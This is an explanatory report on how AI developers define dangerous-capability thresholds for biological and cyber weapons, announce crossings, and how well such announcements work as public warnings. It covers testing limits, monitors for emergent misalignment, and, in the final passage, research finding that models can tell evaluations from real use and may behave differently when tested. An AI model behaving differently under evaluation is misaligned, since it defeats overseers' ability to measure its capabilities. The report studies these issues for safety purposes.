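# Dangerous-capability thresholds as an early public warning of new AI risks

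## Capability thresholds and how a crossing becomes public

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, above all making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. In published safety frameworks, they describe in advance how much of such an ability would call for stronger protection. Each such level is called a capability threshold. A crossing is a company's public statement that one of its models has reached a threshold, or that it is treating the model as if it had. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each have their own thresholds and their own names for them. Such frameworks are widespread among the large developers. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, has published one that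 treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the association's report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

A threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires stricter safeguards. Anthropic calls this arrangement an "if-then" commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about rewriting its framework. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Companies set thresholds mainly so that their own staff know when to act, and the public hears of a crossing afterwards.

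### The wording of the thresholds

Most thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each area of risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one at the Critical level could open unprecedented pathways. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

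The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers only chemical and biological weapons, with one threshold for known weapons, usually called CB-1, and one for novel weapons, usually called CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, matches CB-1 to its definition, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, does the same for CB-2. Google calls the main thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) critical capability levels.

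| Threshold | What a model at this level does |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, once connected to tools and equipment, completes the full making of a biological threat with no human involved |
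| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and executes novel attacks from only "a high level desired goal" |
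| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons, and to deploy them |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Substantially raises the abilities of "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
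| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of this kind |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at the same scale |

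In biology, crossing a lower threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 warns of amateurs using kinds of weapons that already exist. Anthropic describes these amateurs as having a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The upper thresholds concern people who are already skilled and lack only what very few specialists know. Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates of leading programmes. A model crosses CB-2 if it could take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing an agent to spreading it, for a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

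OpenAI's High cyber level covers models that let attackers do much more of what they already do, while its Critical level covers models that enable attacks defenders have not seen before, on systems built to withstand attack. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025 it listed them as a capability under "ongoing assessment", and its 2026 table of thresholds does not include them. An Anthropic model can therefore become very good at hacking without crossing a threshold the company could announce.

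Google's levels are harder to check from outside because they rest on an estimate of harm. A tester can establish whether a model wrote a working exploit, but whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale" also depends on how many attackers there are and what they would attempt. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* similarly bases its thresholds on how far a model helps someone towards a scenario that could end in catastrophe.

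Whether a model provides "uplift" also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google's is a world without generative AI. All three baselines stay fixed as the technology advances, so a company could announce a crossing that is correct by its own definition even if a rival's model had offered the same help for a year.

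Google also sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, because it tests models at intervals and a model could pass a critical level before the next round. An alert may draw on test results, expert opinion or other information. When a model triggers one, Google assesses how near the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level, Google may move the alert threshold. OpenAI also fixes scores in advance, but reaching one indicates that a model may have reached the capability threshold itself. In April 2026 Google added a tier, tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) presents this tier as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner.

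### From a trained model to a public statement

Before a company can announce a crossing, it must choose which models to test. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any substantially more capable agentic system (one that carries out tasks over many steps), even if only its own staff will use it. Smaller or adapted versions of a model that fell below the High threshold normally need no further measures. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions only if they are materially more capable. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

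Dangerous-capability evaluations come next. They test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI starts with automated tests. Those for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it, and include questions on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. These tests measure proxies for the capability. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may involve experts probing the model, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation.

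A model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to bring out its full ability through tools, prompting or further training, a process called elicitation. OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still regards the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model, because elicitation techniques keep improving. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, so companies sometimes make a precautionary designation, declaring a threshold crossed because they cannot rule the capability out.

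At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. It weighs the scores along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. It then sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

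Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors, normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors impose anyway. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a committee or officer. Outside experts may contribute evidence at all three companies, but the developer, which hopes to sell the model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

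Most of what the public then learns comes from a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to disclose the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this material. Readers get the company's account of the evidence but do not observe the Safety Advisory Group's discussion of it.

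Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months in addition to its system cards. It marks where it has removed material from the public version and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. It must commission an outside review if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 alone does not trigger one.

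Under its framework, Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework does not commit Google to telling the public at that point.

Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model can exist for some time before outsiders learn what it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During the first two stages, only OpenAI's staff and any testers it invites can observe the model. Anthropic has given itself 30 days to publish an analysis of certain models that it uses only internally, but this deadline applies to risks from misaligned models and automated research, not to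 the risk that a model could help with biological weapons.

Companies can also disclose a possible crossing earlier than their frameworks require. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework itself was under revision. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Outsiders had therefore known of OpenAI's suspicion for 25 days before the company confirmed it. OpenAI chose to disclose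 the suspicion, since its written commitment to disclosure concerns major deployments.

### Where the idea of an early warning came from

The hope that testing could reveal a danger before it harms anyone predates all of these announcements. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several laboratories and universities, proposed that developers test both for dangerous capabilities and for a model's tendency to use them. It also proposed using the results to guide decisions about training and release and to keep policymakers informed.

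Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed at the time to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which describes its processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks.

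In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study that compared two groups of participants working on the steps towards creating a biological threat. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The larger aim was to develop a method that could give early warning of this risk in later models.

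Governments took up the approach in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to GovAI, legislation in California, New York and the European Union has since built on company frameworks.

Each developer still defines its own capability thresholds. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on capability and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model passes one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

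Calling a crossing an early warning raises three questions. The first is whether the models that companies place at a threshold have the ability that the threshold describes. The second is whether the announcement comes before people misuse the ability, with time left to prepare. The third is whether anyone can use one crossing to estimate when the next will come and what harm will follow.

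## What a company claims when it says a threshold has been reached

News that a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold invites the conclusion that people can now misuse the model in the way the threshold describes. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The company states that its model has reached level L.
2. The company makes that statement only when its tests show that the model meets the definition of L.
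3. The tests measure what a real attacker could do with the model.
4. Therefore, the capability that L describes has arrived.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but few announcements satisfy all of them. This is because companies make four kinds of statement that a casual reader can take to mean that a threshold has been reached.

| Statement | What the company asserts | Where the reasoning breaks |
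|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold reached | The model passed a lower mark, set so that models reach it before the capability threshold | The company has not said that the model reached L |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence does not show that the capability is absent | The company has described a gap in its evidence and made no finding about L |
| Treated as reached | The company is applying the safeguards for L as a precaution | The company has acted without tests that show the model meets the definition |
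| Judged to be reached | The company believes the model meets the definition | The tests may not match what real attackers could do |

A company can say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, which is a claim about evidence, or it can treat the threshold as reached, which is a decision about safeguards. Companies often do both together, but not always. OpenAI published its doubt about Astra well before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic once decided on safeguards for a model before it had that model's test results.

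Even a firm judgement, such as OpenAI's statement of 1 September about Astra, rests on tests that differ from real attacks. No company can ethically have people build and release a weapon to see whether a model helps, so testers in biology measure knowledge, planning and separate parts of the task. They also want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, whereas most attackers would have to get past the filters on the public version.

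### How companies have worded their announcements

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of safeguards that its policy then required for models at the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic was still working out whether the model needed these safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need" for them and calls the step "a precautionary measure". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tests for CBRN weapons, and some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried before.

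Anthropic explained in the accompanying post that the safeguards applied to any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The second premise therefore did not hold, because Anthropic's policy required it to act before its tests could show that a model met the definition.

Anthropic also made part of the decision before it had the results. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, but had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for making biological weapons. It then decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next frontier model whether or not it had established that they were needed, because it wanted them in place before they might be required and expected to need practice in running them. The date of the announcement therefore depended on these preparations as well as on what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic added that it might return to lighter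 safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold.

The CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the filters that Anthropic switched on for Opus 4 initially dealt only with biological ones.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The phrase "reached ASL-3" contributes to the confusion, because ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that a company activates, not a capability threshold that a model can reach. Anthropic activated these safeguards for Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold.

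OpenAI has used "treating" in the same way. In July 2025 it made a precautionary designation in biology for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and in February 2026 it made one in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, an essay on limits that AI developers were supposed not to cross, quotes one of OpenAI's biology designations. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating this launch as High capability" but did not have "definitive evidence" that the models could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. That kind of help defines the High level in biology, so OpenAI was saying it had not shown that the models met the definition. A precautionary High designation in cybersecurity likewise leaves open whether the model can automate attacks in the way that level describes.

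When Google reports that a Gemini model has reached an alert threshold, it makes a weaker claim than either of the other two companies does, because the model may still be far from the critical capability level. A headline announcing that Gemini had reached a dangerous level, based on the alert alone, would overstate Google's finding.

Sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still using precautionary language. Anthropic (2026) states in its Transparency Hub, a collection of public model summaries, that it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with ASL-3 protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". It also found that the model does not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The phrase "treating it as" leaves unclear whether Anthropic now believes that Opus 5.5 could significantly help an amateur make a known weapon or still cannot tell. Anthropic also gave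 Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than it had used for Claude Opus 5, including restrictions on biology research that could be used for good or harm, so the CB-1 designation came with more protection than before.

The CB-1 label no longer distinguishes much between recent Claude models. Anthropic applied it to Opus 5 in July 2026, and later to Sonnet 5.5 and to Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. Because Haiku 5.5 is not among the most capable models, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it in this area, without experts or human participants. In June, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop the weapons CB-1 covers. Yet Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests related to CB-1, and Anthropic gave the two models the same safeguards. The official descriptions alone would suggest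 a larger difference between them.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained why its early designation had stayed provisional. By then its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

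A model enters this zone, and receives a precautionary designation, when its developer can no longer make a good case that the capability is absent. It stays there until someone produces good evidence that the capability is present. If Anthropic was right that Sonnet 3.7 was well below CBRN-3, then the first Claude model with the capability could have been Opus 4 or any later model, and the announcement did not establish which.

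The zone can also last a long time. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, writing in a personal capacity, noted that more than nine months after the ASL-3 decision the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The employee expected a long period in which companies could not show that risks were low and could not yet persuade a broad audience that they were high.

This undermined one of the original purposes of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossing to press other companies and governments to act, but it now concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so. The employee thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent significant risk, yet late enough that a campaign for global action could realistically succeed. The employee feared that if one company slowed down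 while its evidence was still ambiguous, others would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

### Early safeguards and a blurred signal

The argument for precaution rests partly on how long it takes to gather good evidence. Anthropic found that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A company that waited for proof would have to hold the model back until the study ended or sell it without the stronger safeguards in the meantime. Acting early also lets staff find faults in the safeguards before anyone urgently needs them.

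The known drawbacks were moderate. Anthropic's filters need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but the company later reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. The employee credits the policy with making the models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving help they should refuse), but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. There is therefore a good case for switching on safeguards when a company cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

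A threshold's value as a public signal is more doubtful. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* complains that when a capability arrives, people argue about definitions after the model is already in use. It also points out that no clean public measurement shows when a model first gave novices real uplift. In the discussion beneath the essay, one participant argued that each line people draw and then ignore weakens the next, and worried that the public might eventually regard even a deadly AI-aided chemical attack as one more crossed line.

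These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can activate safeguards early and still tell the public how likely it thinks the model is to have the capability. Anthropic gave no such estimate with its designations of Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. Readers could not tell whether it thought the chance was one in twenty or nine in ten, although either might justify the same filters.

One proposal would make the signal clearer by adding intermediate warning levels between thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2. Each level would mark the removal of a bottleneck, a step where people trying to make a weapon usually get stuck. Companies would commit in advance to measurable triggers, such as how quickly participants in an uplift trial complete a step or how often a human has to correct the model. They could set separate levels for knowing what to do and for carrying it out.

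The proposal for intermediate levels addresses an imbalance in how companies use partial evidence. A company needs reason to believe that the model could stand in for a leading specialist at every stage, from designing an agent to releasing it, before it declares CB-2 crossed, so it can declare CB-2 not crossed by pointing to one stage where the model still falls short. Strong performance at the other stages doesn't change that finding. With intermediate levels, such performance would trigger a warning, and the company would have to justify any decision not to strengthen its safeguards.

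This kind of warning would also be more specific than an alert threshold, because it would identify which step had become easier and for whom. But the tests would still be proxies, and removing one bottleneck may matter little if another remains. In the comments on the *Smokey* essay, one commenter argues that no model can replace the controlled ingredients, costly equipment and practised laboratory skills that chemical weapons require. Another insists that very small groups can get the equipment and that a model could guide a novice through much of the work. A bottleneck warning would help the public only if experts broadly agreed on which steps hold attackers back.

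Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards. In biology, Anthropic already has an unofficial level between CB-1 and CB-2, since it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2. It has not named that level or published a rule for when a model enters it.

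### What "not reached" asserts

A finding of "not reached" can mean that a model failed the relevant tests by a wide margin, as Anthropic believed of Sonnet 3.7, but it can also be an uncertain judgment. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements suggest that Anthropic expected the model to seriously help capable attackers, but not to replace the rare specialists the threshold describes.

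The negative finding therefore depended heavily on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed only weeks before. Anthropic (2026) dates the change to 26 May on its policy updates page and says it was meant to better track the threat of concern. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic presents the new wording as a clarification. Someone who remembered only the earlier version could reasonably have read the sentence about well-resourced attackers as announcing that the threshold had been crossed.

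Anthropic has also handled doubt differently at its two thresholds. It treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the lower threshold because it was unsure, but it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper one even though the judgement was unclear. The degree of doubt may have differed, and Anthropic did reach a view on Mythos 5, which it had not yet done on Opus 4. Still, a reader who assumed from the Opus 4 case that Anthropic announces a threshold whenever it is unsure would wrongly conclude that it was sure about Mythos 5.

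Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down on its own if a model crossed an upper threshold. The employee who led the rewrite of the policy recalled that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The new policy removed the requirement.

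Some negative findings depend on judgement because the tests have become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to another commenter under the *Smokey* essay, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. Five answered "probably" or "yes", and the company then interviewed those five again but not the 11 who had said no. The commenter objected that Anthropic had scrutinised only one side's answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking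 down.

Anthropic also infers some findings from the results of other models. It concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not reach CB-2 partly because more capable models had not reached it. This is reasonable as long as a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at the skills that matter, which needs checking. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, and a ranking by overall ability would have hidden this. It then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

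### When a company publishes no finding

A company's silence about a threshold is weaker evidence than a statement that the threshold has not been reached, because the silence can have several causes. The company may have no threshold for that capability, as Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. It may consider a new model too similar to an older one to need a fresh assessment. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing a new analysis between its regular Risk Reports only if a publicly released model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. A company may also have finished its tests but not yet released the model, or it may never have tested for the capability.

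Outsiders can sometimes fill part of the gap by comparing models. Anthropic argues that if a model is below CB-2, a weaker one probably is too. Conversely, if one company cannot rule out a capability in its model, and a rival's model does equally well on the relevant tests, then nobody has good grounds for ruling it out in the rival's model, regardless of what the rival has announced. The comparison requires results from the same tests, with similar effort made to bring out each model's full ability. Without such results, the rival's silence is not evidence either way.

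## How to score a crossing as a warning

Judging whether crossings work as warnings requires comparing what companies announced with what their models could actually do. Each comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Company declares a crossing | Hit | False alarm |
| Company declares no crossing | Miss | Correct silence |

Precautionary designations count as alarms in this table. If a company raises no alarm and the model lacks the dangerous capability, the result counts as correct only if the company tested the model, because otherwise it was right by luck.

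### What an alarm does to the odds

Two rates describe how well a company's announcements track the truth. The detection rate, s, is the share of models with the capability for which the company declares a crossing. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of models without the capability for which it declares one anyway. Someone reading an announcement wants to know something different, namely how likely it is that this particular model has the capability. That also depends on p, the chance the reader would have given before the announcement. Bayes' theorem combines the three:

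chance after an alarm = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the chance of a hit, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm, true or false. When the company has tested a model and declared nothing, the same reasoning gives:

chance after silence = (1 − s)·p / ((1 − s)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

Suppose 1,000 models come up for testing and one in five has the capability, so p = 0.2. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any company.

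| Outcome | Ordinary rule (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) | Precautionary rule (s = 0.98, f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 196 |
| Misses | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 240 | 400 |
| Correct silences | 560 | 400 |
| Chance the capability is present after an alarm | 43% | 33% |
| Chance the capability is present after silence | 3.4% | 1% |

Under either rule, an alarm is more likely to be false than true, even though the company catches at least nine in ten of the dangerous models. If a company declares a crossing whenever it is in doubt, the public has more reason to believe that the models it clears are not dangerous, but less reason to believe that the models it names are.

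The precautionary rule avoids 16 misses but causes 160 extra false alarms, or ten for each miss avoided. That is worthwhile if a miss does more than ten times as much damage as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. The tradeoff is worse if people stop paying attention after the first few hundred alarms.

An alarm multiplies the odds that the capability is present by s/f, which is 3 under the ordinary rule and about 2 under the precautionary one. Because s cannot exceed 1, an alarm from a company with a false-alarm rate of one half can at most double the odds, however well its tests catch real cases. If a company declares a crossing for almost every model, both rates approach 1 and the announcement adds almost nothing to what the reader already believed. Anthropic's CB-1 designations may be approaching this point. Most recent Claude models may really have the capability,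 but then a reader should have expected that before the announcement.

The starting estimate matters as much as the tests. Under the ordinary rule, a reader who began at 5% should move to about 14% after an alarm, while one who began at 50% should move to 75%. Two people can therefore trust a company's testing equally and still reach different estimates after its announcement.

### When an alarm counts as early

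A hit can still come too late to be useful. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a paper on monitors that watch a language model for failures such as endless repetition, distinguishes detecting a failure that has already started from warning of one beforehand. According to the paper, scoring a warning requires a recorded time of onset and an alarm threshold set in advance, at the error rate the monitor will have in use.

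Both requirements are hard to meet for company announcements. A dangerous capability has at least two onsets, the day a model first has it and the day someone first misuses it. A crossing published between the two is too late to warn of the first but may still give defenders time to prepare for the second, so lead time runs from publication to the first real misuse. Thresholds are also hard to fix in advance because companies revise their definitions. Anthropic reworded CB-2 only weeks before judging a model against it, so its findings before and after the change should be tallied separately.

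An alarm can also be accurate but give no advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor meant to catch models that start to misbehave as a side effect of further training. In 24 runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour could be dated, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, after it in four and at the same checkpoint in 16, so the median lead time was zero.

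The same monitor raised five alarms that were false at the time, but all five came from runs that later went bad. Company announcements can be ambiguous in the same way, since a precautionary designation can be incorrect for the model it names but correct for its successor. Whoever scores the alarms has to set a time limit beforehand for each to come true, because without one, almost any alarm will eventually look like a hit as long as models keep improving.

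### How testing can fall behind

The detection rate, which the worked example treats as fixed, can drop as models improve. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this drop mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and treat testing as a search for the highest level that a system can be shown to reach. They assume that tests never raise a false alarm, so the result is always a lower bound on the system's true level.

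How thoroughly the tests cover each level u is the test sensitivity, r(u). If a system's true level, Y, is above the threshold, T, the chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing is:

chance of a miss = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to Y

If sensitivity is a constant k, this simplifies to exp(−k·(Y − T)). Testers are likely to miss a system that is barely over the threshold and less likely to miss it as it moves further past, provided they have good tests for the levels it moves through. The estimate of danger also lags the true level by roughly 1/k levels, so halving the sensitivity doubles the gap.

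Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and danger that rises by one level per time step. With sensitive tests, the average delay in detecting the crossing is half a step. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is a little under 10%.

They then let sensitivity collapse above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the sensitive tests and 40% for the weaker ones. The average delay with the weaker tests appears to improve, from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only detected crossings and the slowest cases are now missed. Companies could likewise rank better on average delay by testing badly, unless the ranking also counted misses.

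Testing only for the most severe dangers has its own drawback. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, with weak tests up to level 6 and strong ones above it, the estimate fell far behind the true level before the threshold, and the tests detected the crossing about one step later. People relying on those tests would have seen little sign of a rise, then a sudden jump. The paper therefore recommends splitting a limited budget between tests near current systems' level and tests for more severe dangers.

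Competition makes this harder, because developers racing to release have less time to test and less reason to pay for new tests. In one simulation, early investment keeps the estimate accurate for a while, but then the money runs out and the estimate fails just past the threshold, when people have learned to trust it. A warning can also fail even when the test works, if staff facing a deadline dismiss the result as a false positive.

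These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of any real set of tests, and they expect their assumptions not to hold in practice. Real systems can be strong at one part of a dangerous task and weak at another, which a single scale cannot represent. The model also rules out false alarms, so it covers misses and delays but cannot be used to judge whether a precautionary designation is correct.

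### Why a test misses a capability that is there

Poor elicitation is the most common cause of a miss. Evaluators usually limit how much computing a model can use on a task, measured in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. A low limit can hide what the model is able to do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least ten million tokens to use. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of the tasks that leading models could complete from about two hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

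In the institute's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually gain more from a large compute budget than older ones. A company that tests each generation with the same budget could therefore see its detection rate fall as its models improve, much as Bova and colleagues' model would predict.

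Extra computing does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. In the cybersecurity tests, models also got feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker may not always get. A low score on a small computing budget is a poor reason to rule out skill at long hacking tasks, but it may be a fair measure of how well a model answers questions.

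Budgets are only one part of elicitation. A model may fail because of an incidental obstacle, such as a broken tool or a refusal, that a person could easily have helped it past. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a model's best performance matters more for anticipating danger than its average, but that such help is practical for only a handful of tasks, not hundreds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about one testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

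More elicitation does not improve every kind of warning, though. If a model becomes dangerous only when an expert sets up an expensive run, a warning that it helps novices would be a false alarm, at least until the cost falls. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, since results at large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do and results at small budgets indicate what everyone else could do.

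A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and tasks and asked them to identify which came from evaluations and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

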